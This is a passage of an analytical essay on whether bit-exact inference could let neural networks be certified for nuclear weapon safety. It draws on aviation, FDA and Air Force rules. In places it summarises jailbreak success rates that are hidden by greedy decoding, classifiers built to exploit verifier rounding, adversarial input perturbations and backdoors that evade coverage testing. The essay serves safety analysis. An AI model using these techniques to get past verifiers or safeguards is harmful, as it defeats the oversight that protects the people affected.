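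Outputs are certain to match in every bit only at the fourth level. Converting a model from one framework to another can change even the formula. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, compared how two common training frameworks, Keras and PyTorch, handle the edges of an image in one standard operation. Keras adds padding only on the right and at the bottom, while PyTorch adds it on every side. A developer who converted one directly into the other would get a different function, which more careful rounding would not fix.

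### What aviation regulators require

The main attempt at common rules for this step is a draft standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European standards body's page on its AI committee's work, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The target was previously June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by SAE International and EUROCAE about the seventh draft. The slides also mention about 1,800 comments from a first ballot.

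The draft covers only networks that developers train in advance on labelled examples and that do not change in service, and it goes no higher than assurance level C. Aviation uses levels A and B for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, and a component that could contribute to arming a nuclear weapon would presumably belong there. The draft is therefore a much better precedent for reasoning about copies than for deciding how large a difference to allow in a weapon. Within the draft's scope, the committee treats safety as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

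Published accounts differ on how exact the copy has to be. Gauffriau and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the aircraft should exactly reproduce what the network did in the training framework. In their 2025 paper, researchers from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA interpret the draft as requiring that the copy keep the trained network's verified properties, which allows small differences. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026), the network's description includes "replication criteria" that specify how much discrepancy is acceptable. Claire Pagetti of ONERA is an author of all three papers, so the shift seems to reflect a change in the draft, or in how people interpret it, more than a disagreement between teams. Under the latest interpretation, a developer may choose an exact or approximate copy but has to declare the criterion.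 The final text could still differ.

Valot and colleagues required an exact copy of the trained network for their 2026 weight estimator. The network had already met its accuracy requirements on 2,110 test inputs, and that result could also count for a bit-identical copy. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight matched the trained network on every test input. The ninth, which used fused multiply-add instructions, did not. The same processor matched when the compiler's strict setting disabled those instructions.

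In the 2025 paper, bit-accurate copying is called "a quite hard constraint", but for a small network in C it turned out to need little more than a compiler setting. The engineers had already replaced the network's exponentials with a function that cuts off values below 0 or above 1. They did this to save time and keep values within known limits, but it also made exact copying easier, because different libraries approximate exponentials differently.

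The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) focuses on the result. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers must document every transformation between the trained network and the deployed one, and show that none of them degrades the network's behaviour. The hardware and software must stay consistent with what the developer validated. If either changes, the developer must determine which assurance objectives to reassess, much as Air Force reviewers repeat their analysis after a processor change. EASA does not yet accept networks at levels A or B.

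These rules are still developing. EASA has asked for comments on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and in a paper for a regulators' conference in September, EASA (2026) refers to a proposed third issue of its guidance.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked case by case. One early case was a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. The company described the network's design, operating conditions and training data and supplied test results, and the FAA agreed on how the company could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about ED-324 because the draft focuses more on the development process than on the deployed product. The agency wants evidence about the deployed system, including its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

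That approach makes equality with the trained network less important, because the measurements come from the system that will fly. But equality matters again once someone replaces the chip, because the old measurements then describe a different system.

### "Locked" medical algorithms

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Read literally, the first condition requires identical outputs, so a network on a shared server could fail it when the batch size changed, even if its weights stayed the same.

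In practice, people mostly use "locked" to mean only that an algorithm cannot adapt or change over time, which is how Healthcare Dive, for example, explains it. A network locked in this sense has fixed weights, but two hospitals running it on different processors might not get the same bits.

Under the FDA's newer guidance, which is not binding, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes that lists specific, limited modifications, the methods for testing them and the criteria for accepting the results. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* says that the manufacturer must carry out updates exactly as the authorised plan specifies, and that any change outside the plan, or one that fails its criteria, needs a new submission. A programme office could write a similar plan for replacing a processor, with an exact procedure to follow and acceptance criteria for the updated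 system.

### When a proof describes a different network

Tests cover only the inputs tested, whether reviewers compare the results exactly or within a tolerance, but a mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs. For instance, a program called a verifier might prove that the navigation classifier never reports "consistent" when two sensors disagree by more than a kilometre. Such proofs are among the few kinds of evidence about untested inputs, but arguments that rely on them are also the most vulnerable to small differences between outputs.

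Most verifiers analyze the network as a formula in real numbers, but the weapon runs a program that rounds. Many verifiers account for their own rounding by carrying a lower and an upper limit through each layer, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. The exact answer always lies between these limits, but the program's answer may still fall outside them.

Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits has to add 1000 and five 4s. The exact total is 1020. A verifier that adds the 4s first gets 20, then 1020, without any rounding, so its lower and upper bounds on the total are both 1020. A program that starts from 1000 and adds the 4s one at a time gets 1004 at each step, rounds it back to 1000, and ends with 1000. If the safety requirement were a total of at least 1010, the program would violate it even though the verifier had proved that it was met.

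Researchers first demonstrated the gap on image classifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images that networks misclassified although a verifier had ruled out such errors. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues misled a verifier through numerical errors in its own optimisation software. Better software could fix the verifier's numerical errors, but it could not by itself fix the problem Jia and Rinard found, which comes from the difference between the formula and the program.

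In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that the gap remains even for verifiers designed to handle rounding. They proved that if a program may add numbers in any order, there are always sums for which the bounds computed in one order don't contain the result computed in another. They also built versions of a handwritten-digit classifier that were 98.11% accurate in some computing environments and 0.11% accurate in others.

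The team ran the classifiers in several environments that differed in library, processor and batch size. It also ran eight verifiers on the classifiers in ten set-ups, each of which checked 100 test images.

| What the classifier was sensitive to | Environments where it failed | Verifier set-ups that noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1 of 2 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
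| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

For the easiest version, going from single images to batches of ten switched the behaviour in three of the four combinations of library and processor. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, because those verifiers happened to have wide enough limits or to add in a different order.

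The last row is open to dispute. The classifier never failed in any environment tested, so the verifiers were arguably right about every program anyone ran. Szász and colleagues answer that nobody can list all the orders of addition a complex system might use, so a verifier should account for all of them. This argument is persuasive for a GPU server with a closed library, but much less so for a few loops of C on a single core, where the order of addition is fixed.

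These classifiers were also deliberately built to fail. In an ordinary network with modest weights, rounding changes the outputs very little, and a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic would be wrong only about inputs close to the decision boundary. Nuclear reviewers still have to consider deliberate failures, because NSCCA must account for a developer who is trying to deceive them. The Air Force wants the final analysis done on production-equivalent hardware or a demonstrably equivalent simulation. This is a strong protection, because a network that was wrong 99.89% of the time in the weapon's own environment would fail the first test there. The risk is greater after certification, when a new processor or compiler changes the order of operations and someone argues that the old proof still applies.

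### Proofs that include the rounding

The most direct remedy is for the verifier to add in the same order as the program. In the three-digit example, it would start from 1000 and widen its limits at each step, ending with 1000 and 1050. That range is wide, but it contains the program's answer of 1000, so the verifier would no longer report a total of at least 1010. Szász and colleagues accept that proofs of this kind hold for the deployed program if the program adds in a fixed order and the verifier also follows its number format and rounding rules.

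Limits calculated this way still hold when the software uses a fused multiply-add, the change that spoiled one of the nine weight-estimator set-ups. The fused operation skips a rounding, but its result stays within the limits because the verifier rounded them outwards at both steps. The limits do not carry over to a different order of addition, so a certifier who relied on them would have to repeat the proof whenever a new compiler rearranged the sums. That is a practical reason to fix the order.

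Alternatively, a proof can cover every order by allowing for the worst-case rounding error. For the six numbers above, Jeannerod and Rump's limit on rounding error is about 31, so any order must give a total between 989 and 1051. For the navigation classifier, the earlier worst-case calculation puts each computed logit within about 0.0042 of its exact value. If a verifier proves in real numbers that one logit exceeds the other by more than 0.0085 throughout some range of readings, the FP32 program will give the same verdict throughout that range, whatever order it adds in. A network with enormous weights would have an enormous error limit, so the proof would correctly fail.

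Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the exact worst order of addition is computationally intractable in general. A certifier needs only a limit that no order can exceed, but that limit may be far too cautious, as it is for large language models.

Sums in an integer network do not round, so the order of addition does not affect them, but a proof about the original floating-point network does not carry over to the integer version. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed that verifiers for real-number networks often gave wrong results for the integer versions. Their own tool accounted for every bit of the integer calculation, a method called bit-precise verification.

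This can take a lot of computation. Verifying a real-number network is already NP-complete for the common kind that replaces negative values with zero, so in the worst case the running time of every known method grows very rapidly with the network's size. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved that the bit-exact problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still. They also made the existing method up to about a thousand times faster, but they tested it only on small image classifiers.

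Some networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), Jia and Rinard worked with networks whose weights and internal signals take only two values. Their tool verified these hundreds to thousands of times faster than comparable tools verified real-number networks of the same shape. Such coarse arithmetic limits what a network can learn, so a developer would have to check that the network could still perform the navigation task adequately.

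Reviewers could test the very smallest networks on every possible input. Four 8-bit inputs have about 4.3 billion combinations, and one processor core could run a small integer network on all of them in a few hours. The classifier's 32 inputs have about 10⁷⁷ combinations, so reviewers would need a proof instead.

### Ten thousand stored cases

Suppose the programme office has stored 10,000 sensor readings with the two FP32 logits that the old processor produced for each. It runs the same readings on the new processor and compares the new logits with the stored ones in two ways. The exact check passes a reading only if every bit of both logits matches. The tolerance check passes a reading if neither logit differs from its stored value by more than 0.01.

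| What is different on the new processor | Exact check | Tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler adds in another order, moving logits by up to 0.000004 | Fails on most readings | Passes |
| The code generator wrote the weights with six digits instead of nine | Fails on most readings | Passes |
| One weight is wrong, moving logits by up to 0.006 | Fails on many readings | Passes |
| The program leaves out a constant, moving logits by 0.3 | Fails | Fails |
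| The program mishandles a rare reading that is not among the 10,000 | Passes | Passes |
| The old program had the same error | Passes | Passes |

The first row is arguably a false alarm, but a count of mismatches alone cannot distinguish it from the second and third rows, where the new processor is running a slightly different network from the certified one. Reviewers would have to look at the size of the differences and then find their cause, which the tolerance check by itself would not have prompted them to do.

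A certifier who uses a tolerance can also miss a changed verdict. Suppose a reading had logits of 2.704 for "consistent" and 2.700 for "suspect", and the new processor gives 2.699 and 2.703. Neither logit has moved by more than 0.005, so the reading passes even though the verdict has changed from "consistent" to "suspect". If the gaps between the two logits in the stored readings are spread evenly between 0 and 10, about 20 of the 10,000 readings have gaps below 0.02 and could flip in this way.

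Comparing the verdicts as well would catch any flips among the stored readings with little extra work, but it would not prevent flips in the field. At the same rate, 36 of the 18,000 readings in half an hour of flight would be close enough to flip while both logits stayed within the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance to 0.0001 would cut the expected number to about 0.4. Differences from ordinary FP32 rounding in a network this small should usually stay within even that tolerance, although the worst-case limit does not guarantee it.

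A test with no failures can still miss rare faults, depending on the sample. If the 10,000 readings were a random sample of field readings and none failed, reviewers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 field readings would fail the same check, or about five in half an hour of flight. A fault that affected one reading in 100,000 would have a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample.

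This calculation leaves out an advantage of the exact check. A change in the arithmetic tends to alter almost every output, as it did in the Raspberry Pi test. If the outputs for 10,000 readings match in every bit, the new processor is very probably doing the same arithmetic on readings of that kind, including near-ties. Passing the tolerance check would not support that conclusion. A sensible procedure would be to run the exact check first, trace any mismatch to its cause, and use a tolerance only for differences that reviewers had already explained.

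Reviewers could apply a tolerance to the warning summariser only if they fed the model fixed text and compared its logits at each token. If they let it write freely, the size of any logit difference would mean very little once a single token had changed.

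## Would bit-exact inference make a learned component certifiable?

Bit-exact inference would make the navigation classifier easier to investigate and maintain, but it would not satisfy the Air Force's most demanding criteria. It would help most after an accident. Suppose a flight test went wrong because the classifier reported "consistent" in the wrong place. Half an hour of the classifier's inputs, at 32 FP32 numbers ten times a second, takes up about 2.3 megabytes. If the weapon had recorded them, investigators could run another copy of the classifier on the recording and recover every logit. Without exactness, a near-tie might be decided the other way in the laboratory, and investigators would not know whether rounding, the recording or a damaged processor had caused the difference.

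*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic inference can make language models look safer than they are, but accepts it for regression testing, forensic analysis and scientific audits, where people need to replay past behaviour exactly.

Bit-exact inference would also make it easier for independent laboratories to compare results. If two laboratories run the same program on the same 10,000 readings, they should produce identical files of logits, so they can compare hashes instead of having to agree on how much difference is normal. A mismatch means that one laboratory has a different program, a different setting or a faulty machine.

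Bit-exact inference could also let a weapon check its own hardware. The Department of the Air Force requires software to verify the integrity of hardware that can affect a Critical Signal (8.10.3). At start-up, the software could run the classifier on 100 stored readings and compare the resulting logits bit for bit with stored logits.

These checks can show that the classifier has not changed, but they are no evidence that it was ever correct. Investigators who replayed the failed flight would get the same wrong classification and would still have to work out why the 2,112 weights produced it.

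### The criteria, met and unmet

The table covers the most favourable case, in which the classifier has frozen weights, is written in plain C for one dedicated processor, and produces bit-exact outputs.

| Requirement | Paragraph | Can the classifier meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon carries exactly the certified configuration | 8.3.3 | Yes. Reviewers can compare the program and weights bit for bit. |
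| The program cannot change its own instructions | 8.4 | Yes, if the network does not train in the field. |
| Memory allocation stops after start-up, and the memory map never changes | 8.15.5, 9.2.5 | Yes. The loops can use fixed memory. |
| The order of execution is deterministic | 8.16.2 | Yes. One core runs the same loops in the same order, with no random draws. |
| The program contains no unused code | 8.15.1 | Yes, but this says very little about the weights. |
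| Recompiling the source gives the delivered program | 4.6.2 | Yes for the code, but for the weights only if reviewers can repeat the training. |
| Reviewers can understand and easily audit all source code | 4.4.3.1 | Yes for the loops, but not for the weights. |
| Safety requirements are complete, and developers trace each one to the code | 8.2.1.1, 8.2.3 | Only in a formal sense. |
| The software performs its authorised functions "and nothing else" | 4.6.4 | Tests cannot show this unless they cover every input. |

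Most of the favourable answers in the table come from frozen weights and a simple program. The same choices also make outputs bit-exact, so a developer who met the rules on memory and execution would need little extra work to achieve this. Bit-exactness would not satisfy any further criterion in the table.

The weights are the hard part of the audit. They count as software, and the Air Force requires source code to be intelligible even when a tool generated it. Ordinary navigation software also contains many numbers, such as the settings of a filter that blends inertial and radar positions, but engineers can derive those settings from the known errors of the sensors, and a reviewer can repeat the derivation. Training gives no comparable reason why a particular weight is 0.31 instead of 0.29.

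Tracing presents the same difficulty. Developers have to trace requirements down to the lowest unit of software, "typically the function or procedure". They could put the whole network in one C function and trace every requirement to it. This would arguably comply with the rule, but reviewers still wouldn't know which weights did what. The requirements must also be complete. If someone could write a complete definition of inconsistent sensor data, a programmer could probably turn it into ordinary code, so a developer who chooses a network usually doesn't have such a definition. Individual requirements can still be precise, and a proof about the whole network can sometimes show that it meets them.

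Some of the usual tests work poorly on a network, including the one for the rule against unused code. The Department of the Air Force prefers statement coverage testing, which records whether each line of a program runs during the tests. In ordinary software, this can expose a hidden function, which often needs its own lines that no normal input runs. A backdoor in a network uses the same multiplications as the network's other verdicts, so a handful of readings would run every line of the classifier without revealing anything about the backdoor.

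Bit-exactness could complete the case for certifying a very small network. The Air Force already accepts exhaustive testing in its rule on flash memory. If reviewers tested a network with four 8-bit inputs on all 4.3 billion possible readings, bit-exactness would mean that the results fully described the behavior of every working copy. Reviewers would still need a way to judge whether the outputs were correct. At one bit each, the outputs would also fit in about 540 megabytes, so the weapon could store them in a table instead of using the network.

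### Why a repeatable function can still be unpredictable

Most networks have far too many possible inputs to test them all. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 levels of grey, can take 256⁷⁸⁴ values, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A computer that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷. Nearly all of these images are random noise, so testers can reasonably ignore them and take a random sample of realistic ones. The sample supports a statistical claim about images that arise in the same way, but not about images that an enemy chooses.

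A huge number of possible inputs is not a problem in itself. A routine that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has about 10³⁸ of them, and engineers trust it because they know the rule it follows. Suppose an ordinary navigation check reports "suspect" when two position estimates are more than 1,000 metres apart. A reviewer can read that line of code and test it at 999, 1,000 and 1,001 metres. The reviewer can then predict with good reason what it will do at 5,000 metres, because the code treats 5,000 the same way as 1,001.

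The classifier's code gives no such grounds. Its hidden layers compute 64 sums, and the code either keeps each sum or replaces it with zero. This allows up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, each with a different linear formula for the logits. An ordinary program with 64 "if" statements could have as many paths, but a programmer wrote each condition for a reason that a reviewer can check, whereas training set the boundaries between the network's formulas. Two readings that look alike to an engineer can fall on opposite sides of several boundaries, and running the classifier a thousand times on either reading would not reveal this.

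### Small changes chosen by an enemy

Even a single linear formula can be surprisingly sensitive. Suppose the gap between "suspect" and "consistent" is a weighted sum of 32 inputs, every weight is 0.3 or −0.3, and the current reading gives a gap of 0.5 in favour of "suspect". An enemy who can move every input by 0.06, each in the harmful direction, changes the gap by

32 × 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.576

which is enough to reverse the verdict. Random noise of the same size would hardly ever do it. At least 30 of the 32 inputs would have to move in the harmful direction, and if each direction were equally likely, the chance would be about one in eight million. A tester who added noise to 10,000 copies of this reading would almost certainly see no failures.

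In a well-known example of this effect from 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An enemy of the navigation classifier would have less freedom, with influence over only eight of the 32 inputs, and would have to move each of those eight by about 0.21. The Air Force's rule that software must validate incoming data down to the bit level (8.13.5) might not help, because every altered input could be a valid value.

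Bit-exactness may even help such an enemy. Joshi and colleagues point out that determinism makes an exploit reliably repeatable once someone has found it. An enemy with a captured copy could search for a harmful reading and be confident that it would work on every other copy. Variable rounding would be a poor defence, though, since it could change the verdict only when the logits were nearly tied.

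### The same crisis in different words

A small change to a language model's input can be a change of wording. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China over Taiwan. The models wrote their advice freely instead of choosing from a list.

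The researchers scored how much two pieces of advice differed, based on how well the meanings of their words matched. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. In a trial on general questions, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning.

When sampled at temperature 1, all five models contradicted themselves from one answer to the next. Of two GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, one recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more personnel for now. The other recommended spending $200 million to install automated defences faster, and letting sailors use flares and sound cannons against Chinese maritime militia.

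The more relevant test for a bit-exact system used greedy decoding. The researchers wrote two alternatives to each bullet point in the prompt and combined them at random into 20 prompts with the same meaning. Four OpenAI models answered each prompt once. The answers still differed more than texts with the same meaning should. They varied about as much as random draws at temperature 0.2 and much less than draws at temperature 1, though GPT-4's answers varied less than draws at 0.2. The paper's opening summary states that rewording can produce more inconsistency than random sampling for most of the models, but the detailed results do not support that for prompts with the same meaning.

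Rounding may have caused some of the variation. Shrivastava and colleagues left Claude out of this test because its provider did not guarantee deterministic answers at temperature zero, but OpenAI also warns that identical requests can give slightly different outputs. With only one answer to each prompt, the test can't separate the effects of the wording and the server. With bit-exact inference, any difference between the answers would have come from the wording.

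These models are now old, and newer ones may well be steadier. Joshi and colleagues report a later comparison of 17 models on four language tasks, using the original questions and reworded versions with the same correct answers. With greedy decoding, Claude kept 79% to 82% of its original accuracy on the reworded questions. It kept 85% to 91% when the researchers randomly sampled ten answers to each question and took the most common one. This improvement is compatible with bit-exactness, because a server with fixed seeds and batch-invariant kernels could repeat the whole vote exactly.

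Developers of the warning summariser could reduce this problem by having ordinary code put satellite and radar data into a fixed format before the model reads it. They could not do the same for intelligence reports that people write in their own words. If two analysts reported the same facts in different words, the model could produce conflicting summaries, even if it always produced the same summary for the same report.

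### Does determinism hide failures?

Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a tester who looks at one answer per prompt misses most of its behaviour. Suppose a model's greedy answer to some prompt is harmless, but a random draw has a 1% chance of being harmful. A test with greedy decoding records no risk. The chance that at least one of *k* random answers is harmful is

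1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ

which is about 15% for 16 answers.

The paper illustrates this with prompts that ask for dangerous help, taken from collections such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench. It compares one greedy answer with eight randomly sampled ones and counts an attack as successful if any of the eight is harmful.

| Model | Successful attacks, one greedy answer | Successful attacks, any of eight random answers |
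|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% |

On these figures, the models that look safest under greedy decoding have the largest share of hidden failures. But the caption attributes the trend to "our simulations", so the numbers are better read as an illustration than as measurements. The paper is also inconsistent about DeepSeek-R1-Distill, because one passage groups it with models whose failures are partly visible in a single answer, although its greedy rate is the lowest in the table.

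A similar comparison for reasoning has another weakness. It counts a problem as solved if any of 16 random answers is correct, and one of its three problem sets consists of yes-or-no questions. Tossing a coin 16 times would give the right answer to such a question at least once more than 99.99% of the time.

More fundamentally, these experiments compare greedy decoding with random sampling, whereas batch-invariant kernels make the arithmetic repeatable. Developers can still sample on a server with repeatable arithmetic, or use greedy decoding on one with variable arithmetic, which would hide the same 1% of harmful answers. Joshi and colleagues draw this distinction early in their paper, but much of their argument against deterministic inference is really an argument against judging a model by one greedy answer.

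A developer could reply that testers should sample widely and that the fielded system should then give one fixed answer. This works for prompts that testers have tried. With greedy decoding and exact arithmetic, the fielded system will give the harmless answer they saw, which avoids the 15% risk that sampling in the field would create.

The reply is weaker for prompts that nobody has tried. An answer with a 1% probability under one wording could be the most likely answer under another. Sampling can reveal that such an answer exists, but not which wording would make it the most likely. In Shrivastava and colleagues' tests, rewording and low-temperature sampling produced similar amounts of variation, which is some reason to use one as a guide to the other. But the two methods could vary by similar amounts and still produce different answers. Besides sampling, testers would have to run the exact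 field configuration on many rewordings.

Fixing the output also has a practical drawback. An officer who doubts a summary and asks for another will get the same text, and could easily mistake it for confirmation. Disagreement among random answers can be a useful warning, and Shrivastava and colleagues cite research that uses it to detect made-up statements in a model's output. The summariser could produce ten drafts with recorded seeds and mark the points on which they differ, and investigators could later reproduce all ten.

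Hidden answers are much less of a concern for the navigation classifier. It has only two answers and computes both logits every time, so testers can read the gap between them without sampling. But they can't see how the gap behaves on readings they haven't tried.

### Identical copies fail together

Engineers often protect against failure by installing three copies of a component and taking a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the vote is wrong with probability

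3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 0.001, this is about three in a million. Over the 18,000 readings in half an hour of flight, one classifier would make 18 mistakes on average and the vote would make about 0.05.

Three bit-exact copies that receive the same readings would all make the same 18 mistakes, so a vote among them would not correct any. Duplication still protects against a fault in one processor, but not against a wrong answer that comes from the weights. Likewise, if 400 missiles carried the same classifier and met the same kind of jamming, their classifiers could fail at the same time.

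Training the copies separately helps only to a limited extent, because networks that learn from the same data tend to make errors on the same cases. Two of Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, each wrong about 10% of the time, disagreed on 10.6% of images. If their errors had never coincided, they would have disagreed on 20%. Both were therefore wrong on at least 4.7% of images, compared with the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

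Some Air Force rules already favour combining components that work differently. Navigation sources may not need their own independent analysis if a weapon combines at least two that rely on different physical effects, such as an inertial system and a radar (5.1.1.2.2). Developers checking a write-once disc must use different software from the program that wrote it (6.4.4). By the same reasoning, the best program to pair with the classifier would be an ordinary one that uses other sensors. Engineers could compare only the final outputs of the two, so they would still want a second, identical classifier if they needed to detect small hardware faults.

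### Isolation and simple checks

A programme office could instead design the system so that much less depends on the network. The most complete way is to give the network no route to a Critical Signal. The Department of the Air Force recommends keeping software components out of each other's memory by running them on separate single-core processors or under an operating system that strictly partitions memory (3.3). Separate cores on one chip are generally not enough, because they can share memory and cache. The warning summariser could meet these conditions, because it doesn't need to send anything to a weapon. The navigation classifier could not, because its job is to help decide whether arming may proceed.

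The classifier could keep part of that job if it could only block arming. An ordinary certified program would check the navigation data, and arming would proceed only if that program reported "consistent" and the classifier did not report "suspect". A wrong "consistent" from the classifier would then do no more harm than leaving the classifier out, provided that designers did not relax the ordinary check because the classifier was there.

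The drawback would be false alarms. If the classifier wrongly reported "suspect" once in 10,000 readings, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false objection in half an hour would be about 83%. Designers could require several objections in a row, but successive readings are similar, so one mistake would often be followed by another. Wrongly disabling the weapon would also matter because the Air Force's surety policy covers weapon effectiveness too.

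Another design places a simple check after the complicated component. For example, the manual describes a device between a weapon's main processor and a critical function, which readies the weapon for use (7.3.4). The processor regularly sends "keep alive" messages, and the device deactivates all critical functions if they stop. Because the device has only one job, designers can make it small and easily show that it is safe. They then have less to prove about the reliability of complicated software such as the operating system.

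That device would detect a classifier crash, but not a wrong answer delivered on time. Checking the answer would require independent information. For example, certified code could block arming whenever the inertial and radar positions were more than a kilometre apart, regardless of the classifier's output. Reviewers could verify that limit by reading a few lines of code, without understanding the classifier's weights.

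The limit would not cover a weapon that was 600 metres off course, or one whose two sensors were wrong in the same way. These are the cases where a network might be worth having, but nothing would check its output in them. The designers would have little reason to add the network if the simple check caught every dangerous error. Otherwise, they could add it as an additional check, but could not rely on it when arguing that the weapon was safe.

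### When people rely on the advice

Isolation stops a learned component from sending a dangerous command, but a person who believes its advice can still act on it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that this is why keeping humans in control is not enough. It is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders depended on AI assessments, or if AI shortened the time to decide so much that they had to.

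The Air Force's exemption for mission-planning software shows how this gap can arise. The exemption relies on an operator to enter the targeting data. That is a good safeguard if the operator knows what the target should be, but a much weaker one if the operator is copying coordinates from a model and has no other way to check them.

A similar limit applies to the last step before launch. Software may issue the final irreversible signal only after two distinct human affirmations that nobody could make by accident (8.11.5). This requirement protects strongly against a slip of the hand but not at all against a shared false belief. If everyone involved has read the same mistaken summary, adding more people may not help. Bit-exactness could make this worse, because several officers who asked separately and received identical text might treat it as several pieces of evidence. Shrivastava and colleagues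 also cite research by Mary Cummings showing that people tend to trust automated systems too much.

A simple program could compare the number of missiles in a summary with the number of tracks in the radar data, and block the summary if they differed. But no such program could decide whether the evidence justified "probable launch" or only "possible launch". The officers would need to see the original reports, and have enough time to read them, to judge that themselves.
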